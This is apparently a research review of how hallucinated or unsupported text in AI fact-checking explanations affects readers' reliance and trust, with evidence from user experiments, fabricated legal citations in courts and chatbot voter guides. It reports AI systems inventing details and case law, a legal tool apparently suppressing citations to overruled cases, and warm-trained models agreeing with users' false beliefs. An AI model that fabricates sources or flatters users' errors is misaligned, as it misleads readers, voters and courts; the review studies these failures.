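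Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, each within a paragraph of fewer than 180 words. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

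Unsupported text is harder to notice than a contradiction, which any careful reader can see. If a model adds without support that Fritz Edmunds was a retired teacher, nothing else in the explanation conflicts with it, so a reader could discover the problem only by opening the evidence.

### Who opens the evidence

Most people don't open a source if they have to follow a link to it. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer more often than those who had links but did not click (37.0% compared with 24.2%), but they were still wrong most of the time. The people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with. Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were real and relevant, and found them mostly accurate, which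 a fact-checking system cannot guarantee.

Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right about half of the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 visited none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task could have affected it. People also visited more websites when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

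Checking other sources did not reliably help either. The number of ordinary websites people opened did not predict whether they answered correctly, but consulting another AI tool did. This may be specific to the questions, which Yazan and colleagues designed around conflicting or misleading search results. Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot that included emojis and opened by praising the question. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other participants did, though the effect on their accuracy was not significant.

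People look at evidence far more often if it is right in front of them. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, who had interviewed professional fact-checkers, later ran an experiment on ordinary readers with another colleague. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each came with a verdict from a small Qwen model, a percentage for the model's certainty, and two documents that opened within the same page. The design was 3 × 2 × 2:

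- One group saw an explanation of the verdict, one an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and one only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.
- Every participant saw both right and wrong verdicts.
- Every participant saw verdicts with high certainty and verdicts with low certainty.

Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In pilot sessions, the researchers had asked people to judge the claims "true" or "false" themselves, but they read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI.

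Only three participants never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They opened fewer documents when they had an explanation. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Warren and colleagues summarise this as people using the evidence less often, but the share of decisions for which participants said they had used it hardly differed, at 68% without an explanation and 65% and 71% with one. Many people apparently read one document instead of two and still felt that they had consulted the evidence, so they will miss an unsupported detail if it concerns the document they skipped.

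People used the AI's verdict in 73% of the cases where it was right and 36% of those where it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to either figure:

| Group | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. This is encouraging, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether access to it prevented over-reliance. The explanations themselves may have helped because, unlike GPT-3.5's summaries, they included quotations from the documents and described how each affected the verdict. Participants with doubts could also easily choose "do more research", whereas those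 in the experiment by Si and colleagues had to choose true or false. The 36% is therefore not comparable with the 65% of wrong verdicts that people accepted in that experiment.

The documents did not show who had published them, so participants looked for other signs of reliability, and several treated statistics as one. Readers who open the evidence therefore still have to judge the source and compare its content with the explanation.

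### A wrong explanation under a correct verdict

All of these experiments vary whether the verdict or answer is right. An explanation counts as wrong if it defends a wrong conclusion, and participants count as resisting it if they reject that conclusion. The experiments therefore don't test correct verdicts whose explanations contain something false, which may become the more common failure as verdicts improve. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) suggested "bad" explanations for correct answers as a topic for future research. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) sorted earlier research by whether the advice and the explanation were right, and listed only three studies that combined correct advice with incorrect explanations.

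In their own experiment, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style. Some worked without help, some received only an AI's advice, and others received the advice with either a correct or an incorrect explanation. When the advice was correct but the explanation was not, people performed worse while they had the AI's help. They also performed worse afterwards, when they classified buildings on their own, and gave poorer descriptions of how to tell the styles apart, having learned the false reasons. A fact-check could similarly leave a reader with the right verdict but a false belief about why it is right.

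Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, come closest to testing irrelevant text. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated ChatGPT. Six of the answers were correct but were explained with an irrelevant reason. In one puzzle, the odd word out was "flowers" because the other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation given was that they were colours. Students solved significantly fewer of these puzzles than of the seven with correct answers and sound explanations. Their confidence was not significantly lower, so Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading.

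That inference is doubtful. The students had the correct answer in front of them, so some may have got a puzzle wrong because they distrusted the explanation and rejected the answer along with it. Cabitza and colleagues describe this as the effect they were looking for. A lower score could therefore mean that students noticed the bad reason rather than missed it. The two sets of puzzles were also different, so one may have been harder, and 22 people are too few to rule out a drop in confidence.

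*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) tested how incorrect explanations affected 136 people identifying birds. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. It also points out that this experiment and the ones on buildings and puzzles all treated explanations as either right or wrong, whereas real explanations can be slightly wrong.

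They therefore varied the degree of error. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify a graph, using a highlighted region that supposedly showed what the AI had relied on. The highlighting overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The study tested explanations of an AI's reasoning and used pictures instead of prose, so it applies only loosely to fact-checking. It still raises the possibility that small errors in an explanation make little difference to what people understand.

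Other research on hallucination also tends to put the falsehood in the answer itself. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews user studies, including one in which an AI-generated persona made up an answer to a question it had no data on, and the researchers recorded whether people adopted it.

None of these experiments adds a single unsupported detail to an otherwise sound fact-checking explanation. A reader could overlook such a detail and still reach the right verdict, so measuring only verdict accuracy would not be enough. To test this, researchers could give some people an accurate explanation of the Foxworthy verdict and others the same text with the unsupported detail "a retired teacher" added after Edmunds's name. Both groups would have access to the article on the same page. The researchers could record who opened the article, ask people to mark any statement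 it did not support, and ask a week later what they remembered about Edmunds.

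## Does hallucination reduce users' trust?

Hallucination reduces users' trust when they notice it, but often they don't. Research papers commonly state that hallucination erodes trust, without distinguishing errors that users notice from those they miss. An error that users miss gives them no reason to trust the system less, and an invented detail may even make an explanation more convincing.

Trust here means a user's belief that a system is reliable. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how credible or accurate they find the output. The measurements below come from studies of chatbots and question-answering systems, so they apply only indirectly to fact-checking.

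### Confidence in answers that may be wrong

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from an explanation if an answer is right. They showed 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's responses, and asked how likely each response was to be correct. They also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but did not show this to the participants.

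Of these people, 122 saw the models' ordinary explanations. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that people had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

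| Model | Type of question | Answers that were right | Score for the model's own confidence | Score for people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Short answer | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were right, but little of it reached people through the explanations.

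The other 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none. They did not get better at spotting wrong answers, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Many fact-checking explanations are about as long as the long version, so readers may trust a verdict more just because a paragraph accompanies it.

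Specific details can have a similar effect. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. The workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, although the rest include cases where they had no preference. In their comments, they often favoured an answer because it was clearer or more practical, and concrete examples often increased their trust, whether factual or not.

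These comments suggest that an invented detail could make readers trust an explanation more. "Edmunds, a retired teacher" sounds better informed than "Edmunds" alone. Irrelevant text may have a different effect, because readers can recognise it without opening a source. One worker, for example, saw little use in a broad answer to a question specifically about meat dishes.

The experiment is small, and six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the comparisons, so the figure of 84 may reflect the preferences of a few people. The weaker answers were also not necessarily false, so preferring one was not always a mistake.

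### Fluent and friendly wording

A chatbot's manner also affects how much people trust it when it is wrong. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found this information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

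Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the common assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. A chatbot that answers a person's exact question conversationally weakens that assumption. However, everyone in the experiment received false information, so it measured the effect of the chatbot's style, not of its errors. A conversational style might increase trust in true answers just as much.

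In a 2026 experiment, researchers at Radboud University tested a chatbot that was either fluent or curt and gave either correct or hallucinated content. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated a fluent system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

It would be easy to conclude that the errors made no difference, but the result does not show that. Let b be the rating of the curt, correct chatbot, f the increase from fluent wording and h the decrease from hallucination. If the two effects simply add up, the ratings are:

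| | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Curt | b | b − h |
| Fluent | b + f | b + f − h |

A fluent chatbot that hallucinates and a curt, correct one could get the same trust rating for two reasons. Fluency and hallucination may have no effect on the ratings, or hallucination may lower trust about as much as fluency raises it. In the second case, the fluent writing hides the loss of trust caused by errors. The size of that loss presumably depends on whether people notice the errors, so it could be small for readers who know little about the subject of a fact-check.

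Training a model to be friendly may make it less accurate. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), models trained to be warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors during a difficult quiz. Warmth, politeness and a conversational style are different qualities, so a result for one may not apply to the others.

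### Warning readers about possible errors

Warning people that a system may be inaccurate could make them distrust everything it writes, including what is true. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fakes of Varying Shades* by asking 419 people to rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, contained a minor hallucination or contained a major one. Half of the conditions included such a warning.

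People rated the genuine answers as the most truthful, followed by those with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones. Likes and shares followed the same order. The warning helped people detect hallucinations and did not significantly change how truthful they found the genuine answers. This is close to ideal, because trust fell mainly in the answers that contained hallucinations. The results also show that readers can sometimes notice errors without help, although minor errors reduced an answer's credibility less. Unsupported details in fact-checking explanations tend to be minor.

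Liao and Sundar had less success with a small icon warning that information might be incorrect, which alone did not reduce trust in the false health information. Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge accuracy, which may have made them take the warning more seriously than someone who just wants an answer would. The two experiments also used different warnings and subjects, so the reason for the different results is uncertain.

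A warning can also be about a particular answer. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin some explanations with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" and others with "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording with all three models. The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's own confidence. For a model with confidence p and two cut-off points, the rule was:

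- use "not sure" if p is at or below the lower cut-off
- use "somewhat sure" if p is between the two
- use "sure" if p is above the upper cut-off

Under this rule, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Steyvers and colleagues got this result by keeping only the existing ratings where the wording happened to fit the rule, so nobody in the experiment used a system that followed it. The rule also uses confidence in the answer as a whole, but a fact-checking system could be rightly confident that Foxworthy did not write the list and still invent Edmunds's profession in the explanation.

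Łajewska and Balog tested more specific notices. The workers compared two answers, then saw the same pair again with added information about quality. For one third of the comparisons, this was a list of supporting passages or a notice that the answer had no traceable origin. For another third, it was links from each statement to its source or a notice that the statements could not be reliably checked. For the remaining third, it was a notice about whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic or left some out.

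With this information, the workers trusted the better answer more in 165 of 300 comparisons, up from 84. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. The links for individual statements produced 27 of these switches, the lists of passages 23 and the notices about coverage 19. With 100 comparisons for each kind of information, these differences are too small to rank the three kinds.

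The workers still did not favour the better answer in 135 cases, even though the notices came close to identifying it. Some said that sources didn't matter for subjective questions. The experiment may also overstate the benefit, because people who see the same pair twice with a new notice can guess that they are supposed to reconsider. Every notice was also true, whereas a fact-checking system would need to detect its own unsupported text, and false alarms would reduce trust in statements that the evidence supports.

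### After a reader finds an error

Liao and Sundar's experiment compared four versions: one with the icon, one with no verification option, one with a button that users could click to see whether evidence supported the answer, and one with a button that they had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of users clicked when it was optional.

When checking was optional, the people who checked may already have had doubts, so part of the difference in trust could have existed before they clicked. A drop in trust among people who were required to click is better evidence that the check itself reduced trust, because they did not choose to check. However, all of the information in this experiment was false. In a system that is usually right, most checks would confirm the answer, and a verification button could increase trust instead.

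Discovering an error can also change what people think a chatbot is. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp and colleagues (2025) had 20 people use an early version of ChatGPT that responded to their requests with nonsense, and then interviewed them. People who had a background in computer science or often used such models saw the nonsense as an error, while novices took it as a sign that the model was acting on its own. The chatbot had seemed soothing and polite, but some came to see it as an obscure "alien" and others as a potentially hostile, human-like being.

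The change was abrupt, but the interviews did not measure how much trust people lost. Nonsense is also obvious, unlike most unsupported text, and a wrong date in a fact-check would probably not frighten anyone. The difference between experienced users and novices may still matter for fact-checking. An invented detail may surprise people who expect a computer to copy its sources correctly more than those who know that models invent details and can treat it as an ordinary fault.

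Distrust can also spread to the sources that an AI system cites. The BBC surveyed 2,000 people in the UK about AI summaries of news and published the results alongside its study with the European Broadcasting Union. Just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. When people see errors, they blame news providers as well as AI developers. They also blamed linked sources that had nothing to do with the errors, according to heise online's *AI and Hallucinations*. In the survey, 36% thought AI providers should ensure the accuracy and quality of the content, according to Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*.

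Hallucinated explanations could also reduce trust in fact-checking organisations. Suppose a model writes that Snopes identified Edmunds as a retired teacher, and a reader later learns that he was not. The reader may conclude that Snopes made the mistake, unless they open the Snopes article and see that the model added the detail.

The BBC has an interest in this finding, since it and other broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work. A single survey also records opinions at one time, so it can't show how far an organisation's reputation falls after an error or how long the damage lasts. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, which reports on a related survey, gives the finding some support, as it found that people hold media brands directly responsible for AI in the media, though 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern it.

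The claim that hallucination in fact-checking erodes trust is based on studies of rather different errors. Liao and Sundar used seriously false health information, Rapp and colleagues used nonsense, and the BBC asked about news summaries. Readers may plausibly trust a system less after finding one unsupported detail in the explanation of a correct verdict, but these studies did not test that.

### When lower trust is the right response

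Losing trust is a problem only if the system deserved it. Steyvers and colleagues measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by how confident people were, compare average confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. For N answers in M groups, the formula is

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

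where the sum runs over all M groups and nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. A reader who is 95% confident in every verdict has a calibration error of |0.95 − 0.80| = 0.15. If the reader discovers some mistakes and lowers that figure to 80%, the error is zero. Trust has fallen, and the reader has a more accurate view of the system.

Even so, this reader cannot tell which 20 verdicts are wrong. A general loss of trust may also lead people to reject correct answers. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. Most did not know enough about the subject to find a better answer. Wording that matched the model's confidence did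 not make their answers more accurate either.

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that chatbots present a new difficulty for the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources. For example, clumsy prose can be a sign that a human author was careless, but a language model can write an invented sentence as smoothly as an accurate one. A record of checked answers is a better basis for trust, and one error can reasonably lower that trust a great deal.

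Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a system makes an error in 5% of its explanations or in 40%. The expected error rate is then 22.5%. If the reader checks an explanation and finds an error, the higher rate becomes eight times as likely as the lower one, because 40% is eight times 5%. The expected error rate rises to

(8/9) × 40% + (1/9) × 5% ≈ 36%

Each later explanation that the reader checks and finds sound multiplies those odds of 8 to 1 by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. It takes five to bring the odds below even, so trust can recover if the system keeps producing sound explanations. Reading five more without checking them against the evidence should not restore any trust, because each could contain an invented detail that the reader missed.

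## Why does unsupported text matter more when the stakes are high?

An invented detail does more harm when someone is about to act on it. A voter given a false registration deadline may miss the real one, and a judge may sign an order that relies on a case that does not exist. The way people use fact-checks also creates further risks.

People usually consult a fact-check to settle a doubt, so they may stop checking once an explanation gives them an answer. Some evidence for this comes from the experiment that put two documents on the same page as each verdict, where people opened fewer of the documents when they had an explanation.

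Readers may also trust an invented detail more in a fact-check because the text is presented as a correction. A reader might doubt a Facebook post that calls Fritz Edmunds a retired teacher, but accept the same description in a fact-check of that post. The experiments on trust did not test this, because they did not compare the same false detail inside and outside a fact-check.

A single error can also give people a reason to dismiss a sound verdict. If the explanation is wrong that Edmunds was a teacher, someone who believes that Jeff Foxworthy wrote the list can use the mistake to discredit the fact-check. This too is an argument rather than a documented effect in fact-checking, although courts have thrown out rulings over invented sources.

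### How accurate an explanation has to be

The experiment by Si and colleagues with GPT-3.5's explanations and Wikipedia passages allows a rough estimate of when explanations do more good than harm. Compared with the passages, an explanation raised readers' accuracy by 8 points when its verdict was right (87% against 79%) and lowered it by 19 points when its verdict was wrong (35% against 54%). If p is the share of explanations with the right verdict, replacing the passages with explanations changes accuracy by

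8p − 19(1 − p) = 27p − 19 points

The change is positive only if p is above 19/27, or about 70%. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of the claims, so the estimated gain is only about 2 points.

This treats all errors as equally costly. Suppose instead that an error caused by a wrong explanation costs k times as much as an error that a right explanation prevents. The explanations are then worth having only if

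p > 19k / (8 + 19k)

For k = 5 the threshold is 95/103, or about 92%, and for k = 10 it is about 96%. GPT-3.5 falls well short of both. The best chatbots in the February 2026 news test answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly. If they did as well on disputed claims, they would pass the first threshold and narrowly miss the second.

High stakes alone do not raise the threshold. If every error does a hundred times as much harm, the gains and losses grow equally and the threshold stays at 70%. It rises only if explanations cause worse errors than they prevent. In the experiment, people were less confident in their wrong judgements with explanations than with passages, which counts against the idea that explanations cause worse errors by making people surer of themselves. A better reason to think the errors are worse is that a published explanation misleads many readers in the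 same way, and its publisher is responsible for it. The factor of five is only an illustration, since the experiment did not measure the harm from errors.

The calculation also assumes that readers' accuracy stays the same as models improve. But people might check a better model less, and the claims it still gets wrong might be harder. The figures come from only 16 people per group, whose results varied widely. The data are also compatible with a gain of 4 points and a loss of 25, which would put the threshold at 86%, or a gain of 12 and a loss of 13, which would put it at 52%.

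"Right" here refers only to the verdict, so an invented detail in the explanation does not count as an error if the verdict is correct. Readers also had the passages in front of them, so they didn't have to search for them.

Explanations can do harm on some claims without this being visible in a single average. GPT-3.5's verdict was right 80.4% of the time when the ten passages contained all the evidence needed, but 67.6% of the time, just below the 70% threshold, when some was missing. That comparison is inexact because people also did worse with incomplete passages, but missing evidence still matters because new claims often have little available.

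### Law that does not exist

The best-documented consequences of unsupported text come from courts. Like a fact-checking explanation, a legal brief argues for a conclusion and cites sources. The opposing side has a strong motive to check those sources.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By May 2026 it had 1,398. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters. These counts also depend on how many people use AI and how carefully courts check for falsehoods, so they are not error rates.

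Some of the falsehoods changed the course of a case. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in the murder case of Hannah Payne and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users. The Supreme Court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Judges in one county near Atlanta now require lawyers to disclose AI use in motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

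Two decisions from April 2026 show how invented sources can defeat a conclusion or argument that might have been sound. A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. An appeals court in Iowa treated a litigant's issues as waived because she had given no valid authority for them. Judges have complained that fake citations distract from the merits of cases, according to Bloomberg Government. Readers of a fact-check are not bound by a court's rules, so they may be more or less forgiving than judges.

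Legal publishers sell research tools meant to prevent such errors by searching a legal database and giving the results to a language model. Some companies advertised these tools as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

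| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, complete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 45% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same overall rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, so it had more chances to make errors and users had more to check.

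In most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues list, the cited source is real but does not support the statement. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in a case on repaying fraudulent loans. In another answer, it attributed a defendant's announcement to the court. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state-owned land as current law and cited the decision that had struck it down. A lawyer who checked only that the cited cases existed would have missed these errors.

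Westlaw's tool also took some statements from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it adds citations after writing the answer and suppresses any to overruled cases. That would leave readers without a source for the statements most likely to be false.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes testing whether an authority supports the particular statement, given factors such as jurisdiction and date. In a case described by Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a Delaware lawyer removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place.

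The tests used deliberately difficult questions in spring 2024, so the rates do not describe everyday use in 2026. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study did not cover two newer products, Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé. Both appear in Charlotin's database. On the same day in April 2026, two federal courts in California penalised lawyers $1,001 and $2,500 over filings linked to these products. These cases show that errors still get into court filings, but not how often. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

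### Voting and health

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every county in the country. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports the results for more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots did not name the address's congressional district in 48% of the guides. They named the wrong district in 22% of the rest, or about 11% of all the guides (0.52 × 0.22).

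A news report on the test, Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026), carried the subheading "A nearly 48-percent error rate". That figure counts answers that gave no district, rather than answers that gave the wrong one. A voter who gets no district can look it up, but a voter who gets the wrong one may study candidates who are not on their ballot.

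Some of the false information came from the chatbots' sources. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The answer was faithful to its source, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Claude introduced one list with "Here's what I can confirm" and then included two people as candidates for the US Senate in Wyoming who were running for state offices. Most guides included a warning or a referral to an official site, often below a long and partly incorrect answer.

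In another study, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, as McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October. In 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, the error could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline or the day to vote. Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one voting question in three, and ChatGPT to one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

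States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI, found that accuracy was improving, but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

It is unclear how many voters such errors reached. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew survey that put the figure at 8% of voters. The tests scored answers but did not track what voters did with them.

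False health information could do even more harm. A patient who acted on the claim about ginger and cancer from Liao and Sundar's experiment could die, though the experiment measured credibility, not treatment decisions.

### What fact-checkers ask for

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professionals, who wanted explanations that make errors easy to find. They asked for links to sources, and they wanted to know why a system considered a document relevant and which part of the document led to the verdict. A Polish fact-checker who investigates manipulated videos asked for timestamps and screenshots that she could inspect and show to readers.

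Professional fact-checkers prefer primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because they add interpretation. Automated systems tend to rely instead on news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. An explanation can be completely faithful to such evidence and still fail to meet professional standards.

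Fact-checkers also want reasons for uncertainty. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish interviewee said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason, for example that the author of a key report had often had papers retracted. If evidence is missing, the system should identify what is missing so that a fact-checker can ask an expert. Some interviewees publish a verdict of "unverifiable" because readers benefit from knowing that a common belief has no good data behind it. A model that fills the gap from memory hides the lack of evidence.

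The explanation should also describe the search in terms a journalist understands, such as which posts the system searched and which keywords it used. The interviewees disagreed about whether the explanation must be faithful to the model's reasoning. Three would accept one that was clear to readers even if the model worked differently. An American journalist worried that the system might be "hallucinating the methodology".

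These requirements reflect how much checking goes into a published fact-check. The American journalist had rechecked one story about seven times, and at one Polish organisation the whole team must agree before an article appears. Nine of the ten interviewees raised the need to verify a system's output, although ten interviews, all in English, cannot represent the whole profession.

### Compared with no check at all

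Professional checking is too slow and scarce to cover most claims. Warren and colleagues cite a May 2024 count of 439 fact-checking projects in 111 countries, many of them short of money. Some of their interviewees had given up on checking claims because they lacked information. Without a quick and imperfect explanation, most claims may go unchecked.

Data from Si and colleagues support this reply. Compared with no help, an explanation raised people's accuracy by 26 points when GPT-3.5 was right (87% against 61%) and lowered it by 14 points when GPT-3.5 was wrong (35% against 49%). These figures make the threshold much lower.

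| What the explanation replaces | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, fivefold cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 8 points | 19 points | 70% | 92% |
| No help | 26 points | 14 points | 35% | 73% |

GPT-3.5, at 78%, passes both thresholds in the second row. Explanations also save time. In ten minutes, a person could judge about ten claims with explanations and get 7.4 right on average. With passages, they would have time for only four, and if they guessed the other six without help, they would get about 6.5 of the ten right.

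The comparison with no help favors explanations because participants had to answer true or false. In everyday life, a person without a fact-check can remain undecided, which is often better than believing something false. The benefit may also depend on the reader. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations helped ordinary people identify false information, but not journalists.

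*A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) gives the reply some further support. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used a chatbot based on nonpartisan sources rated its information as trustworthy and reported a stronger intention to vote. These ratings and intentions do not show that the answers were accurate.

The threshold depends on what the reader would have done without the explanation. Someone who sees a rumour while scrolling would probably not have checked it, so the lower threshold is reasonable. A voter can find a registration deadline on an official website, so an explanation that replaces a visit to that site has to meet a much higher threshold.

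## Does a faithful explanation have to be less fluent?

An extractive explanation, made of sentences copied from the evidence, cannot contain invented details, but it often reads badly and may not explain the verdict. An abstractive explanation, which the model writes in its own words, is smoother but leaves more room for error. The systems researchers built between 2020 and 2023 show this trade-off between faithfulness and readability. But the errors seem to come from rewriting, which can damage a text without making it more fluent.

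### One claim written four ways

In *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*, Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021) use a health claim from the Covid-19 pandemic, "EU suspends delivery of 10 million masks over quality issues", to show how their program edits copied sentences. The first two rows of the table quote from their example, and the last two are invented for comparison.

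| Way of writing | How it reports the suspension | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | "We have decided to suspend future deliveries of these masks" | The exact words of the source | The sentences may not fit together |
| Copied sentences, then edited | "The Commission has decided to stop future deliveries of these masks" | Shorter text in a better order | "Stop" sounds more final than "suspend" |
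| Summary in new words | The EU suspended deliveries because 600,000 masks fell short of its standards. | One sentence gives the reason | The copied sentences never state that one fact caused the other |
| Free generation | The EU suspended deliveries and asked the supplier for a refund. | The story seems complete | Nothing in the evidence mentions a refund |

The four-sentence copied version opens with masks that lacked European certificates before explaining that the EU had been sending masks to health workers. The editing program put the background first, cut a sentence that began with an unexplained "It", and fixed a clumsy clause. It also shortened "Commission health spokesman Stefan De Keersmaecker" to "De Keersmaecker", so the reader no longer learns who he is.

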